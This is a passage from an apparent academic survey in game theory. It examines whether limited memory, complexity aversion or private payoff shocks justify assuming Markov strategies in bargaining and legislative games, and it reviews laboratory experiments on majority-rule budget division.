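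These guarantees hold when the other players cannot redirect a reward to whoever can refuse a proposal. With two bargainers, there is no third person to reward. People with identical interests cannot gain from each other's losses. When members choose a point on a line, no prospect appeals to those on both sides of the median more than the median itself. This is why patience has opposite effects in the two kinds of game. A more patient member is more willing to wait for the median when choosing a point on a line, but more willing to wait for a reward when dividing money.

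A deadline supplies a guarantee in the last round, but this determines what happens in earlier rounds only if no proposer is indifferent between partners who would gain from being chosen. Models with identical members, which researchers often use to keep the mathematics simple, create such ties. The standard model of five or more legislators who divide money by majority rule without a deadline also has no safe proposal. The prediction in that model comes mostly from the Markov restriction, which needs a justification other than the bounds test.

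## Do limited memory or a dislike of complexity lead to Markov behaviour?

The Markov restriction would have a firmer basis if theorists could derive it instead of assuming it. Players might ignore the past and use Markov strategies because they prefer simple plans to complicated ones, or because they do not know what happened before they arrived.

### Strategies as machines

Theorists often measure the complexity of a strategy by the size of the machine, called an automaton, needed to play it. The automaton is always in one of several modes, which determines how it plays, and a transition rule sets the next mode after each possible event. (Modes are usually called states, but unlike the states in a Markov strategy, they may record events that no longer affect payoffs.) The complexity of the strategy is the number of modes in the smallest such automaton.

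In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, a player who always defects needs one mode, while one who cooperates until somebody defects, and then defects forever, needs two. A stationary bargainer needs one, which contains a proposal and a rule for responding to offers. Shaked's strategies for three bargainers need four, one for each division that the players might expect.

Okbay points out that limiting the number of modes therefore barely affects Shaked's result. The number of modes also doesn't fully measure how hard a plan is to follow. A machine may have only four modes, but a player who joined late might need the entire record of play to work out which mode it is in.

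Instead of setting a limit, one can look for the simplest equilibrium. Baron and Kalai (1990), in *Dividing a Cake by Majority*, adapted the automaton measure to games with random events, such as the lottery that picks a proposer. They found that the simplest equilibria of the majority division game are the stationary ones of Baron and Ferejohn. By contrast, the five-member punishment scheme described earlier needs infinitely many modes, because the reward depends on the exact shares in the rogue proposal.

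Baron and Kalai published the final form of this result in 1993. It ranks the equilibria but does not explain why members would end up at the simplest one. An assumption about voting is still necessary, because the earlier plan, in which everyone votes for (0, 0, 0, 0, 1) and against any other proposal, also needs only one mode.

### Simplicity as a tie-breaker

Chatterjee and Sabourian (2000), in *Multiperson Bargaining and Strategic Complexity*, studied bargaining in which everyone must agree. They assumed that players care first about their share and prefer the simpler of two strategies only when both earn the same. If two strategies are identical except that one sometimes uses information from before the current stage of bargaining, they count that one as more complex.

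A dislike of complexity works against punishments that nobody expects to carry out. In Shaked's equilibrium all three players agree in the first round, so they never use their plans for rewarding and punishing each other. Any one of them could drop those plans and earn the same with a simpler strategy.

Chatterjee and Sabourian prove that the players then behave in a stationary way in every Nash equilibrium. But their behaviour can still produce any division. For example, all three players might always propose (0, 0.5, 0.5) and reject every other offer. They need no memory, because each considers only the current offer. No player can gain by deviating alone, although the rejections are empty threats.

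A dislike of complexity does limit delay. With *n* players, they can agree in any of the first *n* rounds but no later. Suppose three players plan to agree on equal thirds in round 4, when player 1 proposes for the second time, and only player 2's refusal prevents the same agreement in round 1. To refuse the offer in round 1 and accept it in round 4, player 2 has to remember which round it is. Accepting both times is simpler, and it gives player 2 a third in round 1 instead of a third in round 4, which is worth only 0.243 in round 1 if δ = 0.9.

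Chatterjee and Sabourian add noise to the game to remove the empty threats. If players occasionally make unintended offers, a player who plans to refuse a good offer may actually receive one and lose by refusing it. With both noise and complexity costs, only the stationary subgame perfect division remains. Kultti and Vartiainen cite this work for the claim that assuming stationarity loses no generality if players dislike complexity.

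But noise also gives players a reason to remember, so the size of the complexity cost matters. In the version of Shaked's scheme that leaves everyone at least 0.05, player 2 gains 0.005 by rewarding the right person after player 1 has asked for too much. If player 1 does this by mistake once in a hundred games, being able to remember it is worth about 0.00005 to player 2 before the game begins. If player 2 uses simplicity only to break ties, that gain is enough reason to keep the memory, and the history-dependent equilibrium can survive. If player 2 instead trades complexity off against payoffs, player 2 will drop the memory when its complexity cost exceeds 0.00005. The argument for stationarity therefore requires mistakes to be rare relative to the complexity cost.

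A stronger dislike of complexity does not always favour Markov strategies either. A fisherman who follows a Markov strategy may have to choose a different catch for every possible stock of fish. Catching ten tonnes unless somebody took more last season is a simpler plan, but it is not Markov because it depends on past catches.

In repeated games, players can keep a punishment in their strategies by carrying it out during play. Ariel Rubinstein in 1986, and Dilip Abreu and Rubinstein in 1988, studied players who dislike each extra mode in their automaton. Such players cannot sustain cooperation by threatening permanent defection, because a player who expects never to carry out the threat can drop a mode by cooperating unconditionally. Suppose instead that both players defect for two rounds, then cooperate until somebody defects, and then start again with two rounds of defection. With the payoffs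 used earlier and δ = 0.9, each earns 18.1, and no strategy does better against this one. A player needs three modes to play it, two for counting the opening rounds and one for cooperating, so neither player can drop one. Players who merely break ties in favour of simplicity can thus cooperate for most of the game, after defecting in the first two rounds. Bargainers who agree at once cannot keep a punishment this way, because the agreement ends the game.

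### Legislators who were not there

Baron and Ferejohn doubted their own folk theorem partly because newly elected members may not know whom to punish. If each of five members has a 0.9 chance of re-election, at least one seat changes hands in 41 per cent of rounds.

That much turnover need not destroy the punishments. The next proposer has to deliver the reward, and is new only one time in ten. In the five-member scheme, the blockers will refuse even the most tempting rogue offer if they expect the next proposer to deliver the reward with probability at least 0.83. Even if newcomers never delivered it, the probability would be 0.9.

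Muthoo and Shepsle (2009), in *Information, Institutions and Constitutional Arrangements*, show that forgetting can have a much stronger effect. In their model, two legislators serve overlapping two-period terms, so one is always in the first half of a term while the other is about to face the voters. In each period a lottery picks one of them to propose how to divide a unit of money between their districts. If the other refuses, neither district gets anything that period. The legislators care only about staying in office, and their chance of re-election depends on how much money they obtained for their districts during the term.

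Suppose that for every event there is a finite number of periods after which no serving legislator knows about it. Muthoo and Shepsle prove that the legislators then use Markov strategies in every equilibrium without randomisation. Their proof, which adapts one that V. Bhaskar published in 1998, works backward from the date when nobody remembers the event. In the period before that, a legislator may still remember it, but nobody's later behaviour will depend on it. Once the event has stopped affecting anyone's chance of re-election, the legislator's best move is the same whether or not it happened. The same argument then applies one period earlier, and so on.

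The proof also needs a rule for ties. A legislator who is indifferent about an offer must accept it, and one who is indifferent between several proposals must choose the one with the largest share for their own district. Without such a rule, a legislator with two equally good moves could choose between them based on what happened earlier in the game. The legislators must also move one after the other. The result still holds if they lose information more gradually, provided that the probability of having forgotten an event approaches one as time passes.

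In the only Markov equilibrium, the proposer takes the whole unit. Suppose a legislator's chance of re-election is 0.3 after winning nothing, 0.5 after winning the unit only in the first half of the term, 0.7 after winning it only in the second half, and 0.8 after winning it in both. If each legislator is equally likely to propose, the average chance is 0.575, and a legislator can expect to serve 2.35 terms. Now suppose that receiving 0.4 of the unit in the first half of every term and 0.6 in the second would give a chance of 0.75. Legislators who know the history can enforce that split by punishing anyone who departs from it, and can then expect to serve four terms.

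Voters who dislike risk also prefer the steadier income. Muthoo and Shepsle conclude that the founders of a legislature would choose to give its members a reliable record of past actions. They point out that the United States Constitution requires each chamber to keep and publish a journal of its proceedings. A new member couldn't rely on colleagues' private diaries, which might be slanted. This weakens the turnover argument for Markov strategies, since the people who would lose from forgetting can prevent it by keeping records.

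Forgetting can also erase information that a Markov strategy needs. In *What Slips the Mind Stalls the Deal* (2025), two merging firms must choose which firm's software to keep before a deadline. With perfect recall they agree immediately, because the responding firm would accept any offer in the last period. If the responder is absentminded and cannot tell how many offers have been made, the agreement may be delayed. The time left before the deadline is part of the state, so a player who loses track of it cannot follow the Markov strategy that theorists would normally study.

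### One round is enough

Players who remember only the previous round need not come close to Markov behaviour. Herings, Meshalkin and Predtetchinski (2017), in *A one-period memory folk theorem for multilateral bargaining games*, prove this for games that require unanimous consent. Their players may use only what happened in the previous round and what has happened so far in the current one. If they are patient enough, any proposal can be made and accepted in the first round of a subgame perfect equilibrium. The players do not need to randomise or to be equally patient.

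Three bargainers with δ = 0.9 are enough to see how such a short memory can carry a punishment forward. The target is again (0, 0.5, 0.5), and player 1 opens with it. From round 2 on, the proposer gives the whole unit to one favoured player, whom everyone can identify from the last failed proposal:

- If the last proposer kept some of the unit but not all of it, the favoured player is the responder who was offered less than half, or the lower-numbered one if both were.
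- If the last proposer kept everything or nothing, the favoured player is the responder who was not the first to refuse.

A responder refuses if they would become the favoured player under the first rule. Everyone accepts a proposal that leaves nothing for its proposer. When a proposer demands the whole unit, both responders accept if the proposer is the favoured player. Otherwise, the first responder refuses.

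Suppose that player 1 opens with (0.2, 0.6, 0.2) instead of the target. Player 3 refuses, because getting the whole unit next round is worth 0.9 to them. In round 2, player 2 sees from the previous round that player 3 is the favoured player, and should propose (0, 0, 1).

If player 2 demands everything instead, player 3, who also remembers round 1, knows that player 2 is not entitled to the unit and refuses. By round 3 nobody remembers round 1, so nobody can tell whether player 2's demand was legitimate, but the second rule does not require them to. Since player 3 was the first to refuse, player 1 now gets the unit and player 2 gets nothing. Player 3 also gets nothing, but would have got nothing by accepting, since player 1 would then have accepted too.

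If player 1 had opened with (0.3, 0.2, 0.5), player 2 would have been the favoured player and could have demanded everything in round 2, and player 3 would have accepted. Whether this demand succeeds therefore depends on player 1's opening. The two rules support any division that gives player 1 nothing, while the theorem of Herings and colleagues covers all divisions.

Herings and colleagues also show, with a small change to the example, that the players may never agree. Player 1 opens by demanding the whole unit. Whenever such a demand is refused, there is no favoured player, and the next proposer makes the same demand and is refused too. If player 1 instead offers equal thirds, player 2 refuses, demands the whole unit one round later and gets it, so player 1 gains nothing by making the offer.

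### The price of a short memory

These equilibria depend on indifference more than Shaked's do. Player 3 refuses player 2's illegitimate demand but accepts a legitimate one, even though player 3 gets zero in all cases. Paying each punisher 0.05 is enough to remove the indifference from Shaked's scheme, but no payment can remove it entirely when players recall only one round.

If any players in round 2 base their moves on what happened in round 1, one of them is the last to do so. Nobody who moves later in round 2 responds to round 1, and nobody in round 3 will remember it, so each of that player's possible moves has the same consequences whatever happened in round 1. The player would make different moves after different events only if those moves were equally good. The argument extends to any fixed number of remembered rounds, as long as the players move one at a time.

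This is why the theorem of Herings and colleagues is consistent with that of Muthoo and Shepsle, whose tie-breaking rule prevents an indifferent player from basing a choice on past play. Which theorem better describes real players then depends largely on whether they face exact ties, which even tiny private shocks to their payoffs would break.

In a thesis, Okbay concludes that if three or more players bargain in rotation and recall only one round, the stationary equilibrium is the only subgame perfect one. This contradicts the folk theorem for one-period memory. Okbay argues that a responder has little reason to punish a greedy offer, because the next proposer will not know whether the offer was greedy or was what the plan required.

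A difference in definitions does not explain the conflict. Okbay, like Herings and colleagues, lets a responder's choice depend on both the previous round and the current one. Okbay also forbids strategies that depend on the date, but the two rules above never use the date.

The problem is in the proof, where Okbay takes an offer that the others accept after some history and argues that they would also accept it at the start of the game. The next proposer would treat a refusal the same way in both cases. But Okbay also assumes that the other responders would reply the same way, although the definition lets their replies depend on the previous round. Okbay also assumes that the players accept every equilibrium offer at once, which excludes delay. In the example above, whether player 2's demand for everything succeeds depends on how player 1 opened, so the uniqueness result fails as stated.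 It would hold if players always broke ties the same way, whatever had happened in the previous round.

### When players move together

In *Repeated games with one-memory* (2009), Mehmet Barlo, Guilherme Carmona and Hamid Sabourian prove that one-period memory is enough for a folk theorem in repeated games with simultaneous moves, even without ties, if the players are patient and have a rich choice of actions. With only two players, the result also requires a punishment that works against both.

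Players can use small differences in their actions to record the past. Suppose two firms set prices every week and remember only last week's. They normally charge 10.00, and punish any departure with a three-week price war at 5.01, 5.02 and 5.03. If both charged 5.02 last week, they know that this is the third week of the war and that they should return to 10.00 next week. If last week's prices don't fit the plan, they start the war again. Each firm has a positive reason to keep count, because the other is doing so at the same time.

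Bargainers also have many actions to choose from. Okbay notes that a proposer could record the whole history of the game in the later decimal places of an offer, which would hardly change the payoffs. But because bargainers move in turn, someone whose action depends on that record must still be indifferent between the actions it could lead to.

A short memory causes more problems when the players have only a few possible actions. Barlo, Carmona and Sabourian (2011), in *The Bounded Memory Folk Theorem*, give an example from the repeated prisoner's dilemma. Two players take turns defecting, with one cooperating while the other defects, and both plan to defect forever if anyone breaks the pattern. With the payoffs used earlier and δ = 0.9, these strategies form an equilibrium if the players remember everything.

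Now suppose they remember only three rounds, and the oldest of these contains a violation. Both are supposed to defect. But if it would have been player 1's turn to cooperate, player 1 can cooperate anyway. The result looks like the normal pattern, and the violation drops out of memory. Player 1 gets 0 in this round and then 3 in every second round, which is worth 14.2, compared with 10 from permanent defection. Player 1 therefore has no reason to carry out the punishment. Remembering more rounds does not help, since any violation eventually becomes the oldest round the players remember.

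Barlo and colleagues prove that patient players with finitely many actions can come as close as they like to any payoffs that the folk theorem allows, using a long enough but finite memory. From time to time, the players repeat special sequences of moves, and anyone who remembers the latest sequence can tell what they should be doing. The strategies also give players an incentive to play these sequences. In some other models, limited memory leaves far fewer equilibria, but those models add further restrictions, for example that players respond only to other players' past actions, not their own.

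## Do Markov equilibria survive small changes in payoffs?

The payoffs in a bargaining model are only approximate. A legislator may, for example, care slightly about a colleague's rudeness or want to go home early. An equilibrium that disappears when payoffs change slightly is therefore a poor guide to what people will do. Theorists who assume Markov strategies would like to show that Markov equilibria survive such changes and that history-dependent equilibria do not. These are separate claims, and the second needs much stronger assumptions.

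### When the past matters slightly

The Markov restriction excludes strategies only when at least two histories lead to the same state. Suppose three people are dividing a unit of money, and for each unit player 1 receives, player 2's payoff falls by 0.0001 for every unit player 1 has demanded so far. Failed proposals now affect how player 2 ranks later divisions, so they belong in the state. Maskin and Tirole point out that if players always have at least three moves, almost any small change in payoffs gives every history its own state. Every strategy is then Markov, so the restriction excludes nothing.

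Maskin and Tirole reply that a minor cause should have a minor effect. In the game with the grudge, they would keep only those equilibria that are close to a Markov equilibrium of the game without it. This requires such equilibria to exist, and Maskin and Tirole prove that they usually do when the game has finitely many periods and moves. For almost all payoffs that produce a given set of states, the game has finitely many Markov perfect equilibria, and each one is robust, meaning that every game with sufficiently similar payoffs has a Markov perfect equilibrium close to it. This holds even if the change in payoffs makes every past move relevant.

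The proof works backward from the last period. Earlier theorems showed that almost every one-period game has finitely many equilibria, all of them robust. If behaviour in the last period changes only slightly, the payoffs that players expect one period earlier also change only slightly, and the same theorems apply there.

The words "almost all" are necessary. In Maskin and Tirole's counterexample, player 1 chooses Up or Down, and player 2 sees the choice and then plays Left or Right. The payoffs below fit their description, where ε is a small positive number.

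| Player 1's move | Player 2's move | Player 1's payoff | Player 2's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up | Left | 1 | ε |
| Up | Right | 0 | 0 |
| Down | Left | 1.5 | 1 |
| Down | Right | 0.5 | 1 + ε |

For any positive ε, however small, player 2 plays Left after Up and Right after Down. Player 1 therefore compares 1 with 0.5 and chooses Up. If ε is zero, player 2 is indifferent after both moves, so both lead to the same state and a Markov strategy must respond to them in the same way. Down then gives player 1 0.5 more than Up whatever that response is, so player 1 chooses Down in every Markov equilibrium. The game with a positive ε has no equilibrium close to any of these.

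Maskin and Tirole set the example aside because it depends on player 2 being exactly indifferent. If player 2 preferred Left by 0.01 after both moves, Up and Down would still lead to the same state. Changing each payoff by less than 0.005 could not then alter player 2's choice, and player 1 would keep choosing Down.

But bargaining models contain many such ties. In one Markov equilibrium of Norman's three-round game with identical legislators, proposers choose their partners by tossing a coin, and the first proposer keeps 0.70. If member 1 is slightly more patient than member 2, and member 2 is slightly more patient than member 3, the ties disappear and nobody chooses member 1 as a partner in the second round. If member 2 proposes first, member 2 can then win member 1's vote with a share of 0.21 and keep 0.79. The jump from 0.70 to 0.79 occurs however small the differences in patience are.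 Maskin and Tirole's theorem does not cover this game, because there are infinitely many possible divisions, but the equilibrium fails for the same reason as in their counterexample.

### Randomness that only looks random

Doraszelski and Escobar (2010), in *A theory of regular Markov perfect equilibria in dynamic stochastic games*, study games with no last period and finitely many players, states and moves. They vary the payoffs in each state but keep the states fixed, so an irrelevant past event stays irrelevant. For almost all payoffs, the game has finitely many stationary Markov equilibria, and each one shifts smoothly when the payoffs change. Their theorem neither implies Maskin and Tirole's nor follows from it.

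In one example, two firms share a market that is too small for both. Neither earns anything while both stay, a firm left alone earns 1 in every later period, and a firm that leaves sells its equipment for 5. With a discount factor of δ = 0.9, there is an equilibrium in which each firm leaves with probability 1/9 in every period. Staying is then worth 0.9 × (1/9 × 10 + 8/9 × 5) = 5, the same as leaving. If the equipment were worth 5.1, the probability would rise only from about 0.111 to 0.116.

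It is not obvious why an indifferent firm would leave exactly one time in nine. John Harsanyi proposed an explanation in 1973. Suppose each firm privately learns the price of its equipment every period, and the price is equally likely to be anywhere from 4.95 to 5.05. In equilibrium, a firm leaves when its price is above about 5.039, which happens 11.3 per cent of the time. The firm is almost never indifferent, but a rival who cannot see the price might think it was acting at random. As the range of prices narrows, the probability of leaving approaches 1/9.

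Theorists test this by asking whether an equilibrium is purifiable, meaning that it is the limit of equilibria of games with private payoff shocks as the shocks shrink to zero. Doraszelski and Escobar prove that in almost all the games they study, every stationary Markov equilibrium is purifiable. This is reassuring for researchers who use Markov equilibria, but it does not establish whether history-dependent equilibria are also purifiable.

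### The chain store

Bhaskar and colleagues show that history-dependent equilibria do not survive small changes in payoffs in an important class of games. Their leading example is a chain store that faces a new potential entrant every year. If the entrant stays out, both get 1. If the entrant enters, the store can accommodate, which gives the entrant 2 and the store 0, or fight, which gives the entrant 0 and the store −*c*. Let *c* = 1, and let the store's discount factor be 0.9. Each entrant plays once and knows only what happened in the previous year, while the store remembers everything.

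Last year's events do not affect anyone's payoffs this year, so a Markov strategy does not depend on them. In the only Markov equilibrium, every entrant comes in and the store always accommodates.

The store wants to deter entrants. Suppose entrants stay out unless the store accommodated somebody last year. If one enters, fighting costs the store 1 but keeps everyone out from then on, so the total value of fighting is −1 + 0.9 × 10 = 8. If the store accommodates now and fights next year's entrant instead, it gets at most 0.9 × 8 = 7.2. The store would therefore fight every time, even just after accommodating somebody. But then entrants should stay out after an accommodation too, so these strategies are not an equilibrium.

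Randomising solves the problem. The store fights any entrant with probability one half, so entering is worth 1 on average, the same as staying out. Since entrants are indifferent, they can base their choice on what happened last year. They stay out after a quiet year or a fight, and after an accommodation they enter with probability *c*/[δ(1 + *c*)] = 1/1.8, or about 0.556. Fighting is worth 8 to the store, as before. Accommodating brings nothing now and 0.9 × (0.444 × 10 + 0.556 × 8) = 8 later, so the store is also indifferent and willing to randomise. Nobody ever enters, and the store earns 1 every year.

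This equilibrium requires the entrant to behave very differently after two histories that make no difference to the entrant. Suppose that staying out brings each entrant a small private bonus, equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 0.01, and that fighting brings the store a similar bonus. An entrant is then indifferent at only one value of the bonus, which occurs with probability zero. Entrants will come in 55 per cent of the time after an accommodation only if they expect the store to fight with a probability of about 0.497, and will stay out for certain after a quiet year only if they expect that probability to be at least 0.5.

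The store therefore has to fight slightly less often if it accommodated somebody last year. But it has no reason to do so, because next year's entrant will know only what the store does this year. For almost every value of its bonus, the store has a single best choice, which doesn't depend on what happened last year. Every entrant therefore faces the same risk of a fight and comes in with the same probability, so fighting no longer deters anyone. Since fighting costs at least 0.99, the store always accommodates and every entrant comes in. Shocks worth at most 0.01 thus reduce the store's income from 1 a year to zero.

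### Why short memories unravel

Bhaskar and colleagues prove the same result for any game that meets three conditions:

- Only one player moves at a time.
- Every player, with at most one exception, has a limited life and cannot observe events that are far enough in the past.
- The private shocks are independent across players and periods.

Only Markov equilibria are then purifiable. The proof works backward from the point at which nobody remembers an irrelevant event, like Muthoo and Shepsle's proof for legislators. Their proof needed a rule for breaking ties, but this one doesn't, because private shocks give each player a single best move with probability one.

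Private shocks also rule out fewer equilibria than a ban on ties would. A ban would exclude every equilibrium in which players randomise, including Markov ones. For example, a repeated prisoner's dilemma in which two players take turns to move can have a cooperative Markov equilibrium in which they return to cooperation at random after a breakdown. That equilibrium is compatible with private shocks, as is the one in which firms leave the market at random.

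If players choose from a continuous range, the shock must also change how attractive larger choices are compared with smaller ones. A cost shock does this when firms choose how much to produce, but it may not when they set prices for identical goods, because a firm that charges more than its rival sells nothing that period, whatever its costs.

It also matters that the bonuses are independent over time. If an entrant's bonus depended on local conditions that lasted for years, last year's decision would be evidence about this year's bonus. The past would then affect beliefs, and even a Markov strategy can depend on beliefs.

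The limit on memory is essential. An earlier version, *A Foundation for Markov Equilibria in Infinite Horizon Perfect Information Games* (Bhaskar, Mailath and Morris, 2012), shows that the chain store can deter entry despite the shocks if entrants know the whole past. With the bonuses above, entrants come in with probability 0.55451 after one accommodation and 0.55450 after two in a row. This difference gives the store a reason to fight slightly less often when it has just accommodated an entrant, which gives the next entrant a reason to treat an accommodation differently from a quiet year. But for entrants to have a reason to behave differently after two accommodations than after one, the store must also behave differently in those two cases. That requires entrants to distinguish two accommodations from three, and so on without end.

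With shocks, a player can respond to events more than *K* rounds back only if another player responds to events more than *K* + 1 rounds back. This holds for every *K*, so either everyone's strategy is Markov or at least two players have unlimited memories.

Small payoff changes that all players know about have less predictable effects. Bhaskar and colleagues let the chain store's payoffs depend slightly on what happened last year. The store then cannot be indifferent between fighting and accommodating both after a quiet year and after an accommodation, because the future is the same in both cases but the present cost of fighting differs. If fighting costs slightly less after a quiet year, the store will certainly fight then, and entrants stay out as before. If it costs slightly more, the store will certainly accommodate, and deterrence fails. Publicly known changes therefore eliminate some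 history-dependent equilibria and preserve others, while independent private shocks eliminate all of them in this game.

### Where the result stops

When players move simultaneously, an equilibrium that depends on past play can survive small changes in payoffs. Suppose the chain store must decide whether to prepare for a fight before it knows whether anyone will enter, and preparing costs it 0.5 if nobody does. The other payoffs are as before. The entrant stays out and the store prepares, provided that both did so last year. After anything else, the entrant comes in and the store accommodates, for ever. Following this plan earns the store 0.5 a year, or 5 in discounted total, while not preparing would earn it 1 this year and nothing afterwards. Once either has deviated, an entrant who expects accommodation gets 2 by coming in and 1 by staying out, and fighting would cost the store 1 without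 keeping the entrant out in later years.

Every player here strictly prefers their planned move, so payoff shocks of 0.01 do not change what anyone does. Each player responds to what happened last year because the other does so at the same time. Mailath and Olszewski (2011), in *Folk Theorems with Bounded Recall under (Almost) Perfect Monitoring*, prove a general folk theorem in which players have limited memory and strict incentives of this kind.

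This exception matters for legislatures because the result covers members who vote one after another, as in Baron and Ferejohn's model, but not members who vote at the same time. Bhaskar and colleagues argue that theorists often model moves as simultaneous out of habit. They concede that the assumption is reasonable when people choose at different moments without seeing each other's choices, as in a secret ballot.

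The result also requires each signal to describe only one action. In another counterexample, each person in an infinite sequence can pay 1 to contribute to a common project, and gets 2 if the next person contributes. Each person knows how many of the previous two people contributed, but not which ones. Everyone's strategy is to contribute only if both did.

A person who sees two contributions should contribute, because the next person will then also see two. A person who sees none should not, because the next person will see at most one. A person who sees exactly one has to judge which of the two people failed to contribute. Contributing now would persuade the next person to contribute if the earlier one failed, but would be wasted if the later one did. An earlier failure followed by a contribution would take two mistakes, because under the plan a person who sees a missing contribution does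 not contribute either. A later failure takes only one, so it is reasonable to assume that the later person failed and keep the money.

One failure to contribute therefore ends contributions permanently, even though nobody can see more than two people back. Everyone strictly prefers to follow the plan, so small payoff shocks do not disturb it. If people could see exactly who had contributed, the theorem would apply, and nobody would contribute in the only purifiable equilibrium. Cooperation is possible with less information because people cannot tell when forgiving a failure would benefit them.

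Players might also learn about the distant past from their predecessors. Bhaskar and colleagues leave this out of their model but doubt that it would help much. Even if players could inform their successors, there would be an equilibrium in which nobody did. If the value of a firm depended on its history, an owner about to sell would have a reason to report whichever history raised the price. Written records are harder to dismiss, and Muthoo and Shepsle expect the founders of a legislature to require them.

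### Writing the past into the state

A critic could object that any strategy becomes Markov if the theorist includes enough of the past in the state. For example, if the state in the chain-store game included last year's outcome, the equilibrium in which the store tosses a coin and nobody enters would be Markov by definition.

Bhaskar and colleagues answer that a new label does not make an equilibrium purifiable. Last year's outcome still has no effect on payoffs, and shocks that do not depend on it still break the entrants' indifference. Doraszelski and Escobar's theorem does not show otherwise, because it holds for almost all payoffs, and the exceptions can include games in which two states have identical payoffs.

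The answer is different if the label can summarise the entire past. Suppose a public register lists the store as tough until it first accommodates an entrant, and as soft afterwards. Entrants stay out while the store is tough and come in once it is soft. A tough store gets 8 by fighting and nothing by accommodating, since everyone will enter from then on. A soft store cannot recover its reputation, so it accommodates. All these preferences are strict, and the equilibrium is purifiable even though the register has no direct effect on payoffs.

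Doraszelski and Escobar use the same device in the repeated prisoner's dilemma. Their state is "on" until somebody defects and "off" afterwards, and the players cooperate only while it is on. They note that the strategies behind a well-known folk theorem of 1986 can also take this form. Their result that Markov equilibria are purifiable therefore applies to trigger strategies too, once the state includes the trigger, so it gives no reason to keep irrelevant events out of the state.

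Maskin and Tirole's definition excludes both labels, because neither would matter to a player if everyone else ignored it. Bhaskar and colleagues exclude last year's outcome but not the permanent register. Their case for Markov strategies depends on what players can find out about the past, so it is weak when there is a reliable public record.

### Bargainers who remember one round

Bhaskar and colleagues say their argument covers bargaining, among other games, provided that responders answer an offer one at a time. Bargainers usually stay until the end, so the limit here is on how far back their strategies look rather than on how long they play. The players may know everything, but all except at most one must use strategies that look back no more than a fixed number of rounds, even when the payoff shocks are present. Under these conditions, only Markov equilibria are purifiable.

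Herings, Meshalkin and Predtetchinski proved that patient bargainers who look back only one round can agree on any division. *A Folk Theorem for Bargaining Games*, the working-paper version, adds that the players need no public lottery to coordinate.

The two results are compatible because Herings and colleagues require only that the strategies be subgame perfect in a game where everyone knows the payoffs exactly, while Bhaskar and colleagues also require the equilibrium to survive private shocks to payoffs. The history-dependent equilibria in the folk theorem are subgame perfect but do not survive these shocks.

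The earlier example with three bargainers shows where equilibria that depend on past offers fail when payoffs change slightly. In round 2, player 2 may demand the whole unit, and the other two are supposed to accept only if player 1's opening offer made player 2 the favoured player. They are willing to follow this rule because they get nothing whether they accept or refuse. However, play in round 3 does not depend on the opening offer. If each responder has a tiny private reason to accept or refuse, that reason will therefore determine the response, and player 2's demand will have the same chance of success whatever player 1 offered.

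If that chance is positive, player 2 will demand everything even when the plan is to reward player 3, because giving the unit away earns player 2 nothing. If the chance is zero, player 2 cannot get the whole unit by demanding it, even as the favoured player. In either case, the opening offer cannot determine who gets the unit, so player 1 has no reason to fear making a different one.

In each Markov equilibrium that remains, a responder receives δ times their share in the next round. If two of these equilibria gave a player different shares in some round, the difference would have to be 1/0.9 times as large in the next round, and would keep growing until it exceeded the whole unit. The shares must therefore be close to the stationary ones, 0.369, 0.332 and 0.299, if money is finely divisible. Okbay claimed this outcome for bargainers who remember one round. The claim is false when exact ties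 are possible, but private shocks would make it nearly right.

None of this applies to players who use the full record. In the version of Baron and Ferejohn's scheme that gives each punisher 0.02, a proposer gains 0.002 by carrying out the punishment, and the legislators who block an offer that deviates from the scheme gain more than that. Private shocks of 0.0005 are too small to change these decisions. Even with the shocks, therefore, five patient legislators who remember every proposal can sustain any division that gives each of them at least 0.02.

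## Do people in bargaining experiments ignore the past?

In a laboratory, the experimenter sets the rules and pays people according to the result, so researchers know the state much more exactly than they would in a real parliament. They can use this to test the Markov restriction in two ways. They can check whether groups end up where the Markov equilibrium predicts, or whether people behave the same way after different histories that lead to the same state.

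The second test is more direct, because outcomes can mislead. A history-dependent equilibrium may produce the same division as a Markov one. People may also ignore the past completely and still fail to play the Markov equilibrium, because they miscalculate or want something besides money.

### One budget to divide

*An Experimental Investigation of Open versus Closed Amendment Rules* (Fréchette, Kagel and Lehrer, 2003) reports the first experiment on Baron and Ferejohn's game without a fixed last round. Groups of five students divided $25 by majority rule. Each failed proposal shrank the money by a fifth, so δ was 0.8. Most groups played 15 of these games, which the experimenters called elections.

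Participants received new identity numbers before each election, so they could not retaliate in one election for what someone had done in another. Within an election they could punish a proposer, whose number appeared on the blackboard, but not an individual voter, because the experimenters announced only the vote totals. The reward scheme for five members described earlier still works at δ = 0.8, so every division of the $25 could arise in some subgame perfect equilibrium.

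The table compares the stationary equilibrium with the results under the closed rule, which allows no amendments.

| | Stationary equilibrium | Observed |
|---|---|---|
| Proposer's average share in accepted proposals | $17 | $8.30 |
| Next highest average share | $4 | $6.62 |
| Proposals that passed in the first round | 100% | 96.4% |

The prediction about who gets paid was more accurate than the prediction about how much they get. In the last five elections, 65 per cent of proposals gave two members a combined $2 or less.

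Voters refused all 66 first-round offers below $4. They accepted 25 of the 36 offers from $4 to $4.99 and 113 of the 118 offers of $5 or more. Refusing $4.50 loses money on average, because the discounted continuation value is $4. A voter would gain by refusing only if a special reward were likely to follow.

The closed-rule elections can hardly show whether people gave such rewards, because only two of the 55 first-round proposals failed.

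In the sessions that allowed amendments, the stationary equilibrium gives each partner $6, because refusing is worth more to a member who may get to amend a later proposal. Yet voters accepted all 101 first-round offers of $5 or more, including those below $6. Fréchette, Kagel and Lehrer suggest that people compared offers with an equal share of $5, whether or not amendments were allowed. Voting this way is a Markov strategy, because it depends only on the current offer, but it is not the strategy in the stationary equilibrium.

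The evidence for a $5 threshold is not decisive. Under the closed rule, voting yes to $4 or more matches 204 of the 220 first-round votes, while voting yes to $5 or more matches 190. The survey *Legislative Bargaining Experiments* (2020) describes a later experiment in which Guillaume Fréchette and Emanuel Vespa varied the discount factor to tell such rules apart. About 90 per cent of votes were consistent with comparing the offer to the continuation value.

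Fréchette, Kagel and Lehrer also tried to push people toward the stationary division. They ran 25 elections per group and added a graduate student who demanded more and more, following a formula. Participants' own demands rose to an average of $12.05 in the last three elections. But the three times the student proposed the stationary division or something close to it, every intended partner voted no.

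When members amended a proposal so as to leave two colleagues with almost nothing, one of the two was always the member whose proposal was being replaced. This looks like revenge, but someone with no interest in revenge would make the same choice. An amendment has to beat the original proposal in a vote, and the original proposer usually has the largest share to lose, so that member would need the most in return for supporting the amendment.

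Group size matters more than the stationary equilibrium implies. The survey reports that committees of seven delayed agreement more often than committees of three under majority rule, but that delays were equally common in both sizes under unanimity. The stationary equilibrium has no delay in any of these cases.

### The same committee, many budgets

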